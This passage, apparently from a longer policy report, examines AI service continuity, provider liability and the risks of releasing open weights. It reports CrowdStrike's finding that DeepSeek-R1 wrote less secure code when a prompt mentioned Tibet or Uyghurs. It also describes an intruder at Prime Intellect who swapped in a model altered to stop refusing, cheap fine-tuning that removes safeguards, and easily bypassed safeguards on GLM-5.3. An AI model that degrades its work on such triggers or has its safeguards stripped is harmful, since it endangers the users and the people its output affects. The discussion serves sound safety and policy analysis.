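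Long notice is the better rule when waiting to cut off service endangers nobody, especially if the customer runs something like an alarm service. If a customer has missed a payment or the provider wants to retire an old model, for example, waiting only costs the provider some money. Anthropic's policy of giving 60 days' notice before retiring a model fits this rule, although a legal duty would protect customers better.

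Someone outside the company should hear appeals against suspensions and bans, because a provider reviewing its own decisions may keep a large customer it ought to ban, or wrongly ban a small one to avoid a lawsuit. OpenAI restored the account of Jane Doe's stalker a day after suspending it, and an outside reviewer might have spent longer on the case. But the reviewer would have to read private conversations and know something about threats. Courts can hear serious cases, but they are too slow and expensive for most suspended accounts.

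Under an ordinary software escrow, a neutral company, the escrow agent, holds a copy of the program and releases it to customers if the supplier fails. An AI version would need the weights, the software that runs them and access to suitable computers. A store of valuable weights would also attract thieves. The greater difficulty is that, after release, customers would have a powerful model that nobody monitors or repairs. It would usually be safer for the escrow agent to run the service itself for a few months, with the old safeguards in place, while customers find a replacement. Somebody would have to pay for that in advance, and a company like Embodied would have had trouble affording it.

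A customer can reduce downtime by using two suppliers. If each service is unavailable 1% of the time, a customer that depends on one of them loses about 88 hours a year. A customer that can switch instantly between them loses less than one hour, provided the failures are unrelated. Most of this benefit disappears if both services share a model or a data center. The customer also has to test two systems after every update. Each provider sees only part of what a user is doing, so an alarming pattern may go unnoticed when the records are split between them.

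Customers who can choose among suppliers can punish a careless one by leaving, but they can also choose the one with the fewest scruples. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. For the uses that worry people most, competition will protect customers from a provider's refusal but won't protect anyone else from harm, unless the law sets a minimum standard for every supplier.

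## Open-weight release, where the developer gives up control

Publishing a model's weights protects customers from a provider that shuts down or cuts them off, but it also means the developer can no longer repair the copies those customers are running. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Ten months later, outsiders reported a fault that DeepSeek could no longer correct in every copy.

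### A fault in DeepSeek-R1

People often use R1 to write code. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details in a request made that code less secure. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers paired each of 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of phrases about the customer's business or location. They ran each of the 6,050 prompts five times and had another language model grade the results.

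In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no politically sensitive terms. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek did this deliberately. It suggests that training R1 to follow official Chinese views may have taught the model to associate these groups with bad things and therefore behave worse when they were mentioned.

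Having the weights made the fault easier to find. The researchers ran R1 themselves, so they knew that filters on DeepSeek's own app were not causing the effect. A user would probably never have noticed the pattern, because it appears only across many answers and a single insecure program looks like an ordinary mistake. DeepSeek could have looked for the pattern in its own service, but it could not see what R1 was writing on other people's machines.

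| Where the model runs | Who can correct it | What DeepSeek can do |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app and API | DeepSeek | Replace the model for everyone |
| Another company's servers | That company | Publish a new version and ask the company to use it |
| A user's own machines | The user | Publish a warning and a new version |
| Smaller models trained on R1's answers | Whoever runs each copy | Publish new versions of the ones it made |

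CrowdStrike also tested one of the smaller models in the last row and found that it often had the same bias in a stronger form. Correcting R1 would not correct that model, and deleting the files from DeepSeek's download page would not affect anyone who already had them. CrowdStrike did not report whether DeepSeek had fixed the fault.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that, for open-weight models in general, wider scrutiny helps developers correct flaws in future releases, but nothing guarantees that people who build on a model will adopt an update. The discovery may therefore help people who download DeepSeek's next model more than it helps those still running R1.

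### When another company hosts the model

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. They rent access to a copy that another company runs, so the model is still sold as a service, but by a host instead of the developer. An incident at Prime Intellect, one of these hosts, shows how much control a host has.

According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced its copy of a newer DeepSeek model with one altered to stop it refusing requests. The altered copy answered some customers for about 53 hours. It refused 1 of a set of 100 harmful prompts, down from 98 before the alteration. Its scores on ability tests did not change, so customers who didn't depend on the refusals would have had little reason to suspect anything.

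Prime Intellect could investigate its own machines and contact every affected customer, which DeepSeek could not have done for people who had downloaded the same altered copy. However, Prime Intellect does not log requests, so it could only advise customers who relied on the refusals to review their own records. The policy protects privacy, but it also prevents a person harmed by one of those answers from getting a record of it from the host.

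A host is less able to repair a model than a developer that hosts its own. The host can withdraw or replace the model at once, but it may not know how to remove a fault like R1's.

### Who is liable along the chain

R1 is too old for the European Union's new directive, and most victims of insecure code would be businesses, which the directive does not compensate. Suppose instead that a Chinese developer releases a model commercially in 2027. A second company retrains it for household tasks and sells the new version, a third hosts it, and a fourth sells a home assistant built on it. The assistant leaves a heater on, which starts a fire that injures the homeowner.

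| Party | When the directive makes it liable | Most useful defense |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its model was defective | The fault came from somebody else's changes |
| Company that retrained the model | It changed the model substantially | The fault is in a part its changes did not affect |
| Host | It imported the model or put its own name on it; otherwise, probably only if nobody can identify a liable company in the EU | It named such a company, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
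| Seller of the assistant | The assistant was defective, even if the fault was in the model | Few, because it answers for the components it chose |
| Homeowner | Never, as the injured person | Not needed, but carelessness can reduce the compensation |

The second company's defense is awkward to apply to AI. A garage that replaces a car's brakes can show that it never touched the steering, but retraining can change numbers throughout a model. The company's best evidence would be a test showing that the original model, given the same instructions, also leaves the heater on.

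Small changes to a model can also matter a great deal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers compromised a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. The guidelines for the EU's AI Act do not cover such minor modifications. The test under the liability directive depends on performance and risk, not computing power, so a 20-cent change could make somebody a manufacturer. But where safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if the developer's first risk assessment did not foresee it. A careful developer will have foreseen that people would remove the safeguards, which could help whoever removes them avoid liability as a manufacturer. A court would probably try to avoid that result.

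American law has no equivalent list. An injured person would probably have to show that the developer was careless to release the model, or that the modifier, the host or a business user was careless with it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money, not whoever is most to blame. With open-weight models, they may also have to sue whoever they can reach. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, so a local host or app maker may be easier to sue than the developer.

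### The EU exemption for open-source software

The original developer may not be liable at all. Article 2(2) of the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that posts a model online for anyone to use would usually owe nothing under the directive. If a company builds the model into a home assistant, recital 15 makes the company, not the university, liable for the model's faults.

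A free release can still be commercial. Under recital 26, the directive can cover products that a business gives away, for example in a sponsoring campaign. Recital 14 gives two signs that open-source software is supplied commercially: the supplier charges a price, or it takes personal data and uses it for something other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Someone who downloads weights usually pays nothing and provides no personal data, so a company could argue that its release is exempt.

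The argument is weak if the company also sells access to the model, as DeepSeek does. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that DeepSeek raised the peak price of its V4-Pro model from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens in August 2026. Giving away the weights helps advertise the paid service, much like a sponsoring campaign. A small research model that a company publishes and never sells would be a harder case. No court has yet ruled on either kind of case.

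The license terms also matter. Recital 14 describes licenses that let anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, lists the usual criteria for open source, which rule out discrimination against people, sectors or fields of use. The head of the industry group OpenUK explained in Computer Weekly's *Risks of opening up AI* that Meta's Llama 2 license did not meet these criteria because it restricted the number of users. The consultancy inno3 uses the term "open washing" for presenting such models as open.

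A model with a restricted license therefore probably does not qualify for the exemption, even if a charity supplies it. Perversely, a university that forbids using its model for surveillance might lose the exemption, while one that allows every use keeps it.

Even an unrestricted license may not qualify a model for the exemption, because recital 14 also expects developers to share the source code, and many publish weights without the data and code behind them. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) raises a similar doubt about the AI Act's separate exemption. If that exemption requires developers to release their training data, most current open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, would fall outside it.

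### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Our position on open-weights models* that releasing a model's weights can carry more risk than hosting it, because the developer then has great difficulty guarding or monitoring the model and cannot withdraw it (Amodei, 2026). Amodei nevertheless opposes banning open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

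Anthropic's researchers then applied the argument to GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model was good at carrying out cyberattacks and that simple techniques usually defeated its safeguards. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers accepted that GLM-5.3 could also help people defend their systems.

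In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells hosted models and has released no open-weight ones. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model by 6 October. That is only mildly reassuring after little more than a month.

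Keeping a model hosted mainly gives defenders time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. In 2026, Anthropic used such a lead to give trusted defenders early access to its Mythos Preview model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, keeping a model hosted prevents much less harm.

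Supporters of openness want people to be able to examine and change the models they depend on. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that every model carries its makers' assumptions and biases, which others can inspect and revise if the weights are published. The company, which publishes open-weight models itself, also fears that without them expertise will become concentrated in a few laboratories. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

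Another concern is whether a model will stay available. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Washington pulled Fable 5, a hosted Anthropic model, in June 2026. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model that way, although a government can forbid people to use it. When American officials considered restricting open-weight models that summer, an association of start-ups said a ban "would be an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

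Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. Gomes applies this argument to countries, many of which must choose between limited local models and sending their data to foreign providers. Restricting open models could push people toward unofficial tools and less supervised providers. Gomes adds that the cheap attack on safeguards also worked on a hosted OpenAI model that customers could retrain, but a host can at least look for such attempts and close the account.

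Thinking Machines Lab accepts that release is irreversible and proposes widening access in stages, with monitored API access as one early option. Before the company published its Inkling model, four outside organizations tested the model, and the company retrained it to see how dangerous it could become. Widening access in stages seems the most sensible approach, because the developer can still withdraw the model while people are learning what is wrong with it. It would not catch everything, since outsiders who had R1's weights took ten months to report its fault.

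### Would stricter duties encourage release?

If the law demands more from developers that keep control of their models, some might publish their weights to avoid those demands. The legal reasoning is plausible because a developer that no longer sees how people use its model has no logs to hand over and no accounts to suspend. It therefore avoids most of the claims that OpenAI faces over users OpenAI had flagged. Victims will also find it harder to prove which model harmed them.

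Publishing the weights may not end the manufacturer's control under the EU directive. The developer can still publish a corrected version at any time, and an open license authorizes everyone to modify the model. Read literally, the directive counts either as control, even over copies the developer cannot reach. A court might reject that reading, but the developer is safer publishing fixes than relying on that, because the directive excuses a manufacturer when owners fail to install its updates.

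Other duties discourage release. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that broad duties to take care or monitor favor closed models, because an open-weight developer cannot see or control what others do with its model. A court that asks whether a release was reasonable can also compare it with hosting, which always allows stronger precautions. The claim that liability encourages release is therefore more convincing for duties that depend on what a developer knows about its users than for a general duty of care.

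A developer also has to consider what it would earn. In this invented example, it either hosts a model or publishes the weights and stops hosting. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Profit before liability | Expected liability | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular model, hosted | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Popular model, published | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Old model, hosted | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Old model, published | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

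Expected liability for the popular model would have to rise sixfold, to $36 million, before publishing became as profitable as hosting. For the old model, liability is already high enough to make publishing more profitable. Stricter duties are therefore more likely to affect models that a developer was about to retire and could publish instead. Those models might be weaker than the newest ones, but nobody would be responsible for monitoring the copies.

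Little evidence so far suggests that any developer has published weights to avoid liability. Thinking Machines Lab gives other reasons for doing so, though a company would be unlikely to admit to this one. DeepSeek kept its hosted service when it published its models, so it still had a host's duties. OpenAI still hosts the models behind ChatGPT, even though it is defending dozens of lawsuits over the product. The EU directive does not yet apply, so its effect on these decisions is unknown.

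A provider that wants to know less about its users also has an easier option than releasing its model's weights. It can host the model without keeping logs, as Prime Intellect does, and still collect fees.
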